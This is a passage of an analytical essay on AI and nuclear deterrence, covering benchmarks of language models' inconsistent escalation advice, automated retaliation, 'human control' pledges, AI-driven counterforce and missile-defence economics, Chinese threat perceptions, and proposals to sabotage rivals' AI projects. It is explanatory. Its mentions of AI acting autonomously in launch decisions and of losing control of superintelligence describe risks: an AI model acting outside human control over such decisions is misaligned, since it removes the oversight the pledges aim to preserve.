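The models often contradicted themselves. All five answers to the same escalation prompt matched only 43 per cent of the time, and at least four matched 67 per cent of the time. If a model had given its most common answer 85 per cent of the time on every prompt, all five would have matched about as often as they did, but at least four would have matched 84 per cent of the time. The models were therefore probably consistent on some questions and close to evenly split on others. A planner who asked a question only once could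 not tell whether the model would answer it consistently.

Small changes to the prompt also changed the models' answers. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that it may be strategically sensible to advise states differently, though they could not determine from their design whether it was in this case. But an analyst who asked a model what North Korea was likely to do might get a stereotype. When the researchers added two statements that could easily appear in a real crisis briefing, that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response, three models chose nuclear options more often.

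Both studies tested GPT-5.2, but answers to single questions can't escalate over time as a game against an opponent can, which probably explains part of the difference in results. Neither study used secret intelligence or a model adapted for military use, and AI companies have since released newer models. The benchmark has no correct answers to judge the models against, so it is better evidence that their advice is unstable than that it is warlike.

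### Would automatic retaliation deter better?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people would react to a rival's automated threat. They gave British MPs and members of the public a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear attack on any NATO country, including Britain, that helps Estonia. When the threat relied on automation, people found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

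Their explanation is that a leader who threatens a nuclear-armed opponent is usually threatening something suicidal, so the opponent suspects a bluff. Automation appears to take away the leader's chance to back out. Suppose Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO comes to Estonia's rescue, and NATO governments see a 1 per cent chance that a human leader would carry out the threat but a 30 per cent chance that a machine would. Automating the threat would then make a rescue look 30 times as dangerous, even if Russia added no warheads.

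The experiment measured how members of parliament responded to a story, which is limited evidence of how leaders would decide in a war. Members of parliament know more about such choices than most people, but few of them would have any say in this one. In a real crisis, Russia would also have to prove that the automation existed and that nobody could switch it off. It could hardly do that without letting foreign experts examine its nuclear command, and its engineers could change the software after the experts left. The finding gives reason to worry that some government might try such a threat, but it is weaker evidence that the threat would work.

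Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the United States needs its own automatic system for defence. They fear that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to recognize an attack, choose a response and send the order. In their original proposal, AI would detect the attack and direct a response the president had chosen beforehand. An enemy could then gain nothing by killing the president first. A leader who trusted the system might also feel able to wait during an uncertain alarm, as Perimeter's defenders say of that system.

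The United States already has submarines at sea, airborne command posts and a legal order of succession to ensure that it can retaliate after a first strike, and none of them needs a computer to decide that a war has begun. An automatic launch system would also have to be extraordinarily reliable. If the chance of an enemy attempting a first strike were 1 in 10,000 each year, and the system halved it, the system would prevent one attack every 20,000 years on average. To make war less likely overall, it would have to start wars by mistake less often than that. Engineers would need about 60,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch to be 95 per cent confident of this from experience alone.

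Leaders could reduce the danger by switching the system on only in a crisis, although sensors would then detect the most unfamiliar activity and an enemy would try hardest to deceive them. If leaders worry that the president might die before giving an order, they could address that with much less risk by adding ways for a surviving official to reach the submarines.

### What governments have promised

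In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise also covers the information a president receives. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. According to *China says no to AI powered nukes* (Nover, 2024), the Biden administration issued a national security memo in October 2024 that barred using AI to bypass nuclear launch procedures.

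In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress included a related statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no penalty and no test of compliance. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI more generally. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that neither had passed by late November.

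In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024). China had never said this before, MPR News (2024) noted, and Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. The statement covers only the decision, so a government could let AI interpret its warning sensors and still honour it. It also required little change from either government, since neither was about to give a machine control of its weapons. By Jensen and colleagues' count, all of the nine nuclear states except Israel and North Korea have now made some promise of this kind.

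Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the two governments gave different accounts of what they had agreed. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In the remarks reported in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he did not mention nuclear weapons in connection with AI. He described talks on nuclear proliferation as a separate subject, according to Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026).

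The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported Xi as saying the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That sentence doesn't mention nuclear weapons or the armed forces.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day. In the full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders repeat that a nuclear war must never be fought and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they do not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

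A nuclear launch is a major military action, so Bessent's version would cover one by implication. But neither he nor the official Chinese account made that explicit, and the only text that all three leaders approved does not mention AI. The 2024 statement is still the clearest American and Chinese commitment on nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording also covers conventional war, but it sets a weaker requirement, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

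### What "human control" leaves open

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen pledge would work. The pledge does not define a "major" action, specify how much human participation is required or provide a way to check compliance.

The older pledges have similar gaps. Suppose a program reports an attack, recommends a response and leaves a president 90 seconds to approve it. A human makes the decision but has no time to question the report. Or suppose leaders approve a response in peacetime and a machine later determines that the conditions for it have been met. Supporters could say that humans made the decision in advance, but critics would answer that no human had judged whether this particular attack was real.

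A government could promise a human in the loop whether its system waits for an order or fires unless someone objects, but only the first leaves people in control. A more useful promise would specify whether officers must see the sensor readings as well as the program's conclusion, whether a second source that doesn't use the same software must confirm the attack, and what happens if nobody answers.

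Verification would still be difficult. Inspectors can count silos and submarines, but to learn what a state's warning software does, they would have to examine some of its most secret computers, and engineers could replace the software the next day. Governments could more easily exchange written descriptions of their procedures, or notify each other of accidents through the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September 2026 (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). These measures would depend on trust, but each side would have something specific to ask about when the other claimed that humans were in control.

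## Could a large lead in AI overturn deterrence?

A government that keeps AI away from its own launch orders still has to worry about what a rival's AI can design and build. Most claims that AI threatens deterrence are about using existing equipment better, such as by searching satellite pictures with software. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that rapid research and cheap production will matter more. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s a country well ahead in AI could afford satellites and interceptors in numbers no country can afford now.

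### Six conditions for a disarming strike

Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to do at once: keep the enemy from launching on warning, sink its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, shoot down any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that physics rules out none of these, but that they have cost too much on the necessary scale.

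In the longer blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says that suppressing launch on warning is the condition that depends least on AI, because a submarine near the enemy's coast can already hit inland targets in about ten minutes. He expects AI to help most by making large projects cheap, including radar and laser satellites, underwater drones and interceptors in orbit. More satellites would pass over each patch of ocean more often, but seawater would still absorb their laser light just as quickly.

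If an attacker had an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each of the five technical conditions, its chance of meeting all five would be only 59 per cent (0.9^5). Pimpale addresses this with missile defence, which allows the other steps to be imperfect, and his whole plan depends on it.

Pimpale also thinks better accuracy could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Leaders hold back partly because a strike on silos would kill millions of people through fallout. Halving the distance by which a warhead misses cuts the explosive power it needs to about an eighth. Pimpale estimates that warheads landing within 10 to 15 metres of silos could destroy them with 0.3 kilotons each, and that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people. But a 1986 study he cites found that an attack on American bomber bases, which are closer to cities, would kill 4.2 to 6.7 million people through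 blast alone. To keep deaths low, the attacker would need small, accurate weapons for those bases too, and a leader might still refuse to use nuclear weapons however few deaths were expected.

### The cost-exchange ratio

During Cold War debates over missile defence, analysts compared what each side would have to spend to cancel the other's latest purchase. For interceptors,

cost-exchange ratio = (interceptors needed per missile × price of an interceptor) ÷ price of a missile

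If the ratio is above 1, the side buying missiles can outspend the side buying interceptors. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10. He then supposes that AI lowers the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival, without the same AI, still pays $1 million per missile. The ratio falls to 0.1, and building more interceptors becomes rational.

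Lowering an interceptor's cost from $10 million to $100,000 requires a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts that AI will cut costs by about a factor of ten. That would lower the interceptor's cost to $1 million and the ratio only to 1.

The example also assumes that one interceptor stops one missile. Pimpale's own figure for the current American interceptor is a 55 per cent chance of success, so a defender would need four for a 96 per cent chance of stopping a single warhead. If the missile also releases nine decoys that look like the warhead and cost almost nothing, the defender needs 40 interceptors.

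| Price of an interceptor | Ratio with 1 per missile | Ratio with 4 per missile | Ratio with 40 per missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| $1 million | 1 | 4 | 40 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Even if interceptors became a hundred times cheaper, an attacker with good decoys would still have the advantage. AI could change that by distinguishing warheads from decoys, which would help the defender as much as cheaper interceptors would. The dollar figures are illustrative, and a higher missile price would favour the defender.

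The result depends most on the rival's costs staying the same. If both countries' costs fell tenfold, an interceptor would cost $1 million and a missile $100,000, so the interceptor would again cost ten times as much as the missile. Pimpale's argument therefore requires one country's AI to stay far ahead of the other's, however capable the leading AI becomes.

### Could AI make rockets ten times cheaper?

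Pimpale supports his cost forecast with the financial accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on building and launching rockets.

If AI made all the research and office work free, the companies' total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to remove 68 to 80 per cent of the production costs, and for a hundredfold cut, 97 or 98 per cent.

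Pimpale gives some reasons to expect production savings. The production figures include the pay of engineers as well as welders, and most of a component's price may come from design and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Military equipment also involves more paperwork and requires staff with security clearances. These points make a tenfold cut conceivable, at least for some products, but nothing in the accounts supports a hundredfold cut. Both companies are also still developing new rockets, so they probably spend a larger share on research than a factory making thousands of identical interceptors would.

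Pimpale's estimates for real weapons are more informative than the round numbers. He expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million. But he thinks an efficient company could already make one for about $17.5 million, a quarter of today's price, without advanced AI, so AI would account for the remaining sixfold cut. Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for construction work that AI would hardly make cheaper. Including the silo, the price falls from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors to share the cost. If ten shared one $21 million installation, each would cost about $5 million, including its share of the installation.

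He estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost $20 billion, half to build and half to launch. This assumes that reusable rockets will cut launch prices from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. At today's launch price, the same fleet would cost $170 billion, even with the savings he expects from AI. With cheap launches but no savings from AI, it would cost roughly $100 billion to $160 billion, based on inflation-adjusted estimates for Brilliant Pebbles, the cancelled American design. His result therefore depends slightly more on cheap rockets than on AI.

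A superpower could perhaps afford any of these sums over a decade, but the fleet might still be too small. Pimpale assumes that stopping each missile fired from one place takes 10,000 orbiting interceptors, a more cautious figure than the idealized 820 calculated earlier. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors would stop ten missiles. A Chinese submarine can carry 12, so ground-based interceptors would have to stop the other two.

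### How large a lead, and when?

Pimpale expects AI to automate much software and design work by the mid-2030s. He writes that in 2026 AI could succeed about 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person one hour. METR, the research group whose measurements he uses, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. METR cautioned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours.

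This progress could bring Pimpale's date forward for software. It is weaker evidence about missiles, because most of METR's tasks are software tasks that a computer can check. Pimpale acknowledges that AI models are still poor at physical reasoning, though he expects companies to improve this with better training data.

He also accepts that experiments would eventually limit the speed of research. If a ten-year weapons programme includes three years of flight tests and construction that AI cannot shorten, it would still take three years even if the design work were instant. He allows two to five years between gaining a sufficient lead in AI and being able to disarm a rival. On that estimate, a country that gained such a lead in 2035 would be able to disarm a rival between 2037 and 2040.

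Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. If the gap stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building interceptors, and could use it to make cheap missiles and decoys. He thinks the gap may widen as companies guard their secrets more closely and the best AI systems help develop their successors. That is possible, but it is a separate forecast, and his conclusion depends on it more than on the exact price of an interceptor.

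### Weapons programmes that last decades

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), researchers at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear warheads, look at the same problem from the defender's side. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, they write that defence planning has relied on weapons programmes keeping pace with science. The new American missile submarines and silo missiles should serve until late this century, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. Planners therefore have to guess what science will make possible decades ahead.

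AI has already proved some forecasts of this kind wrong. In a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, achieved within a few years. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have provided until about 2045. Generous and colleagues chose these examples because they were dramatic, which makes them weak evidence of how often such jumps occur, but defence planners have to worry about even a rare one.

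AI also makes it cheap to try ideas that will probably fail. Generous and colleagues estimate that a small team of mathematicians might spend a million dollars to produce one promising approach to breaking a code. AI could generate and test a thousand approaches for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. At those prices, the AI search is worthwhile even if each of its approaches is about one three-millionth as likely to succeed as the team's.

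This works when checking an answer costs very little. A computer can quickly check whether a code has been broken, for example. Generous and colleagues include new ways of identifying undersea vehicles among problems of this type, and software for this can be tested cheaply on stored recordings. But the US Navy's programme for protecting its submarines had to test possible detection methods at sea, and a thousand sea trials would cost far more than a few hundred dollars.

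Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they note that a rival would try to keep one secret. They worry most that new discoveries may arrive faster than the United States can modify its submarines and missiles. They suggest preparing many different means of retaliation, including some the country has developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery defeats them all. The means would need to have different weaknesses. For example, Pimpale expects the same radar satellites to search for both submarines and mobile launchers, so a country that added launchers to protect itself against a breakthrough in submarine detection might gain little.

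Other ways to retaliate would avoid missile defences. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's territory in advance. Pimpale considers bombs designed to spread as much fallout as possible, which a desperate state could threaten to explode on its own soil. He thinks the threat might deter, although the bombs would do far more harm to the country that set them off than to others. Generous and colleagues accept that searching for new ways to retaliate could start a destabilizing arms race.

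### From a technical lead to political power

Winter-Levy and Lalwani answered the general argument before Pimpale published his article. They think an attacker would still face several problems even with very powerful AI. For example, some command bunkers are 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knew their exact location.

The defender also does not need equally good AI, since netting and decoys can help hide mobile launchers. Pimpale replies that a country with better AI could invent ways to defeat such countermeasures faster than its rival could invent new ones. That advantage is greatest when the two sides are competing to design new systems, and smaller when soldiers can hang a cheap net in a day and defeating it takes another fleet of satellites.

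Armed forces are also slow to absorb new technology. Even after an overnight breakthrough, commanders would have to test the equipment, rewrite their plans and rehearse thousands of steps without alarming the enemy. A president would still have to trust a strike that nobody could rehearse as a whole, however cheap the equipment became.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that technical superiority would bring political control. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but it did not launch a preventive attack, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept one. It later lost wars to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have struggled to make North Korea give up anything it cares about.

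North Korea shows how much protection nuclear weapons give a weak state, but not what would happen if those weapons stopped working. Vietnam and Afghanistan are also imperfect comparisons, because governing a hostile country is harder than forcing its government to give up a disputed territory. The American nuclear monopoly is the closest case, though the United States then had few bombs and no quick way to deliver them. These examples give good reason to doubt that a country leading in AI could rule the world, but less reason to doubt that it could win a single crisis.

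A commentary from LawAI, a research institute, argues that the winner of a race to build human-level AI would not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survived. It also argues that if deterrence did not survive, threatened countries would probably take great risks to restore it, which would endanger the winner too.

### Deception and the limits of computing

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a more fundamental objection in his 2023 book on AI and nuclear war. He doubts that any computer could reliably give a commander a complete picture of the enemy's forces, however many sensors it had (as explained in Lin, 2025, *More Data Is Not the Answer*).

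One reason is that some of the data will be false. An analyst needs a theory of which reports to ignore, and more reports cannot provide one if the enemy may have faked those too. Geist thinks AI will be especially good at deception. *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz's (2025) review of Geist's book, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes with false radio signals and radar deception.

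The defender also has an advantage in testing. It knows its own launchers and submarines, so it can simulate an attack on them and see which countermeasures work. The attacker has to plan without knowing what the defender has tried.

Geist's other reason comes from the theory of computation. If satellites report 40 possible launchers, and each could be real or a decoy, there are 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion. If the sightings affect one another, for instance because two of them may be the same vehicle, a computer might in the worst case have to check every combination. At a billion a second, that takes about 18 minutes. With 50 sightings it takes 13 days, and with 60 it takes about 37 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more sightings in the same time.

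Lin accepts the mathematics but argues that most real situations may be much easier than the worst case. Roads and driving speeds, for instance, rule out many combinations of sightings. Lin adds that a computer can often find a nearly correct answer quickly. That would be enough for an attacker who wanted to limit damage, but it might not be for one who had to find every launcher. The defender can try to make the problem harder by sending out decoys that fit the real launchers' routes.

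Geist's argument is a good reason to distrust promises of perfect knowledge, but it does not rule out large improvements in finding launchers. Geist also writes in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that AI could greatly affect stability even if retaliatory forces stay safe.

### A race between two speeds

Much of the disagreement is about timing. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress gives one country a military advantage with how fast its rival adapts. If the advantage arrives before the rival adapts, the rival is vulnerable until it catches up. Pimpale similarly considers the speed of deployment more decisive than the absolute quality of the technology.

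Counting from the day the leading country starts work, the period of vulnerability is

gap = (time for the rival to notice + time for it to adapt) − time for the leader to field the new capability

A result of zero or less means that the rival adapts in time. The figures below are invented.

| Leader's project and rival's answer | Leader fields it in | Rival notices after | Rival adapts in | Gap |
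|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orbiting interceptors, answered with more missiles and decoys | 4 years | 1 year | 2 years | none |
| Orbiting interceptors, answered with a new class of submarine | 4 years | 1 year | 10 years | 7 years |
| Better analysis of existing satellite pictures, answered with netting and decoys | 6 months | 3 years | 1 year | 3.5 years |

Rivals can see large construction projects. Pimpale writes that orbiting interceptors would be hard to disguise, and Winter-Levy expects the same of a huge network of underwater sensors. Rivals would have years to respond while the leading country was building, provided their countermeasure took less time than designing a new submarine.

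New software could suddenly allow the United States to find launchers in pictures and signals it already collects, with no new satellite or factory to reveal the change. Winter-Levy thinks this could open larger windows of vulnerability. The danger is greater for mobile launchers than for submarines.

A leader who threatens a rival with a secret advantage reveals that it exists, and the rival can then hide its launchers better. If the leader keeps the advantage secret, it is useful mainly for a surprise attack, which would require great confidence in software that had never faced an enemy trying to defeat it.

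The rival's crews may also defeat a new program without knowing it exists if they routinely use decoys, change their routes and limit radio traffic. For that to work, their government has to keep paying for these precautions even when nothing seems to be wrong.

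## How do states react to a rival's AI when they fear for their deterrent?

If fear of a rival's AI is changing how any nuclear power behaves, the signs should appear first in China. It has far fewer warheads than the United States, lags behind in advanced chips, and keeps part of its deterrent on mobile launchers, the weapons that AI threatens most.

For a New York Times investigation published on 23 November 2026, Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers and interviewed experts and former American officials. Some of the researchers think AI could help the United States find the missiles China would need for retaliation and destroy part of them before China could use them, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, a French account of the investigation.

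### What Chinese researchers are afraid of

Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told a newspaper that China fears an American strike as soon as a weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to a Taiwanese account, 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut American nuclear decision-making time from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026).

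Faster decisions help an attacker mainly against a launcher that comes briefly into view. They would not by themselves help it find any missiles, and a government planning a surprise attack can take days to decide. Suppose an attacker spots the invented launcher used earlier, which drives at 30 kilometres an hour in open country and can be destroyed by a warhead from up to 4 kilometres away. If the attacking missile flies for ten minutes, cutting the decision from 15 minutes to 90 seconds reduces the warheads needed from ten to three. If the missile flies for half an hour, the number falls from 32 to 16.

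Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for SIPRI, describes a 2018 report by the Chinese scholars Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University. They argued that if AI made retaliation less credible, even without making it impossible, leaders on both sides would feel more pressure to strike first. A state that felt exposed might build more dangerous weapons or rush unsafe AI into service. It could also attack or deceive the enemy's sensors, but Chen and Zhu thought these defences could themselves cause accidents and misjudgements. They feared that governments would eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

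The same report is more hopeful in places. Chen and Zhu wrote that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more reliable information about each other, and that a country could respond to AI by strengthening its silos. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and arms control easier to check. Some military researchers also worry about China's own use of AI. In a study this year, two military institutes warned that AI could amplify false information and mislead commanders.

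### Do the researchers speak for China's leaders?

The Academy of Military Sciences is the Chinese armed forces' main research institute, so its researchers probably know what senior officers worry about. But two researchers writing about a scenario does not amount to a policy announcement, and La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the investigation includes no official statement from Beijing. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, told the newspaper that these risks are a major consideration in China's strategic thinking. He is well placed to judge, but he is not a member of the government.

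China's official actions are consistent with this fear but do not prove it. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government said it was improving early warning, command, rapid response and its missiles' ability to survive and get past defences. In July 2026 Xi Jinping chaired a meeting on military uses of AI. China's leaders care about both their deterrent and military AI, but neither the white paper nor the meeting shows that they link the two as the researchers do.

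The number of studies is also weaker evidence than it seems, because papers that rely on the same few American sources are not independent judgements. Saalman points out that Chinese academic work in this field draws on Western writing, particularly American. An American analyst may suggest that AI could find mobile launchers, Chinese researchers may cite the suggestion as a danger, and American officials may then read that China considers the danger real.

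Chinese researchers' articles in open journals are not evidence that the United States can find China's missiles, because the researchers have no obvious access to American secrets. Public technical studies suggest that competent launcher crews can still hide. Chinese intelligence may know more than the researchers, but it has not published its findings.

### How much of China's build-up does AI explain?

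China was reacting to better American sensors long before modern AI. In the 1980s it had very few long-range missiles and protected them partly by keeping the number secret, so an attacker could never be sure it had destroyed them all. As American detection improved, secrecy was no longer enough, and China developed mobile and submarine-launched missiles, according to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. Its leaders still held that a "lean and effective" arsenal was sufficient, a doctrine that CGSR's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) traces to Mao Zedong.

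Xi Jinping began China's current nuclear expansion about ten years ago, before AI could do much of what researchers now fear. Its most visible part, some 320 new silos in the northern deserts, is also an odd response to AI, because silos never move and an attacker can find them without it. The silos make more sense as a way to use up an attacker's warheads, or as a base for missiles that China would launch on warning. A government that no longer trusted it could hide its launchers might want both, so the silos do not rule out a fear of better surveillance. But the accuracy of American warheads would be reason enough to build many silos.

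An outsider also cannot tell from warhead numbers alone whether China is expanding its arsenal because of AI or missile defence. Suppose China wants ten warheads to land after a first strike and expects 20 per cent to survive, 80 per cent of those to work, and 80 per cent of the remainder to get through. By the planners' formula for the chance that a weapon arrives, it needs 10 ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 78 warheads. It needs 156 if AI halves the share that survives or if missile defence halves the share that gets through, and 313 if both happen. Chinese planners themselves may not separate the two threats. Sun described the danger as a combination of AI reconnaissance, precise strikes and missile defence.

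The timing of China's nuclear buildup gives little reason to think AI is its main cause. The Pentagon reported that China's warhead stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because production had slowed, as quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). AI was improving very quickly at the time, so if alarm about it had been driving the buildup, one would expect the stockpile to have kept growing. Production problems could explain why it didn't.

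China may also want a larger arsenal for political reasons. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, explains that Chinese leaders see a stable relationship as one in which the United States accepts their political system and respects what they call China's core interests. They might think more warheads would help secure that acceptance and respect, even if no one threatened the warheads they already have.

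AI probably explains little of why China began its nuclear build-up, but it may have more influence on what China builds next. In a March 2025 article cited by the Jamestown Foundation, a Chinese scholar predicted that American use of AI in nuclear command would lead China to make its forces more mobile and better at getting past defences. The clearest sign of a response to AI would be heavy spending on decoys, netting and new routines for launcher crews, which are much harder for outsiders to see than silos.

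### Russia's older worries

Chen and Zhu wrote that Russia, like China, increasingly feared that the United States would learn to track its mobile launchers. They are Chinese scholars describing Russian concerns, so this is weak evidence of what Moscow thinks. Russia's 2024 nuclear policy lists missile defence, precise conventional weapons and weapons in space among the dangers that deterrence should counter, but does not list AI.

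Russia has about seven times as many usable warheads as China and can lose far more of them before its ability to retaliate is in doubt. Many of its precautions, including Perimeter and the Poseidon torpedo, stem from fears that predate worries about AI, such as losing its leaders or being unable to get past a missile shield. AI could aggravate those fears by making command networks easier to attack or interceptors more effective.

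### How one side's precaution becomes the other's evidence

Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when a state makes itself safer in ways that make its rival feel less safe. The rival responds, and both may end up worse off even though neither planned to attack.

China might strengthen its nuclear forces in response to American preparations for conventional war. In this scenario, American commanders want to find the Chinese conventional missiles that could hit ships and air bases in the Pacific, so they buy more satellites and use AI to search the images. The same satellites photograph nuclear launchers. China can count the satellites but cannot inspect the software, and its planners assume that the United States will use whatever capability it has. They fill silos, improve early warning and put more missiles at sea.

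American officers can see China's new missile silos, but they have to infer why China built them. In October 2021 General John Hyten, then the second-highest-ranking American officer, said that the hundreds of new silos and China's other moves suggested it might want the ability to strike first, according to the NZ Herald. Liang (2026) reports that China says it keeps its forces at the minimum level it needs. American officers have a reason to doubt this, because China has reportedly loaded missiles into some of the silos.

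Fear can also affect forecasts. In February 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that China might reach parity with the United States within four or five years. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the remark approvingly. If parity means matching the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed, China would have to add 230 to 290 a year. Matching the whole American stockpile would take 620 to 770 a year. The Pentagon's forecast of about 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 implies roughly 95 a year.

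The silos then complicate American planning. Aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos would take 640, more than a third of the deployed force, leaving 1,130 for Russia and all other targets. American planners may ask to load more warheads onto existing missiles. Schneider writes that the United States has not yet done so, but it has started the Golden Dome missile defence programme. Chinese planners can see the programme as confirming their original fear, and Russian planners have to allow for any additional American warheads.

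Some of the suspicion is accurate. The United States does plan to attack enemy nuclear forces in a war, and China may want its new missiles partly for coercion. Better communication can clear up misunderstandings, but it does little to ease fears that are well founded.

Each precaution has a cost for the state that takes it as well as for its rival:

| Precaution | What it protects against | Cost or danger | How a rival may see it |
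|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and launchers | Losing most of the force | Expensive, and the rival may build more too | Preparation for a first strike or for nuclear threats |
| Launch on warning | Losing missiles in their silos | A false alarm could start a war | A force that could fire at any moment |
| Delegated authority | Dead leaders or broken links | An officer might launch by mistake or without good reason | A war that leaders cannot stop |
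| Dispersing launchers with warheads fitted | Being caught in garrison | More accidents, and more radio traffic to intercept | Preparation for an attack |
| Jamming or destroying satellites | Being tracked | Could begin the war it was meant to prevent | An attempt to blind the enemy before a first strike |
| Decoys, netting and better routines | Being found | Constant practice and moderate expense | An irritation, but little direct threat |

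Delegation may be the most dangerous of these because it is hard to supervise. Suppose a leader lets ten commanders launch on their own judgement, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so wrongly in any year. Over ten years the chance of a mistaken launch is about 1 per cent, ten times the chance with one commander. The precaution helps only if an enemy tries to kill the leadership or cut its communications.

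China appears to have kept tight central control of its nuclear weapons so far. Saalman cites research concluding that a nuclear order would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, to the launch units. If China stops storing most of its warheads apart from its missiles, it will be better protected against a surprise attack but will give up some of this control.

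Decoys and camouflage netting are the best choice for a government worried about its deterrent, because they can't be used to attack a rival. But missiles are more impressive on display, so a government that wants to look strong may prefer them.

### Would states sabotage each other's AI projects?

A frightened government could also attack the rival's AI directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such attacks as a form of deterrence.

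Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state which alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might be able to overpower every other state, or might lose control of the AI. Rivals would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded. They would spy on it, then secretly corrupt its software or damage its equipment, and if that failed they might openly attack its data centres. If every government expected this, none would try to race ahead alone. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. To keep it stable, they want states to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and to build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

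Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project differs from nuclear deterrence because sabotage has a deadline. A country that has suffered a nuclear attack knows about it, and its submarines can retaliate the next day. A saboteur has to discover the project, decide to act and succeed before the project is finished. If each of these steps has a 70 per cent chance, sabotage stops the project only about 34 per cent of the time.

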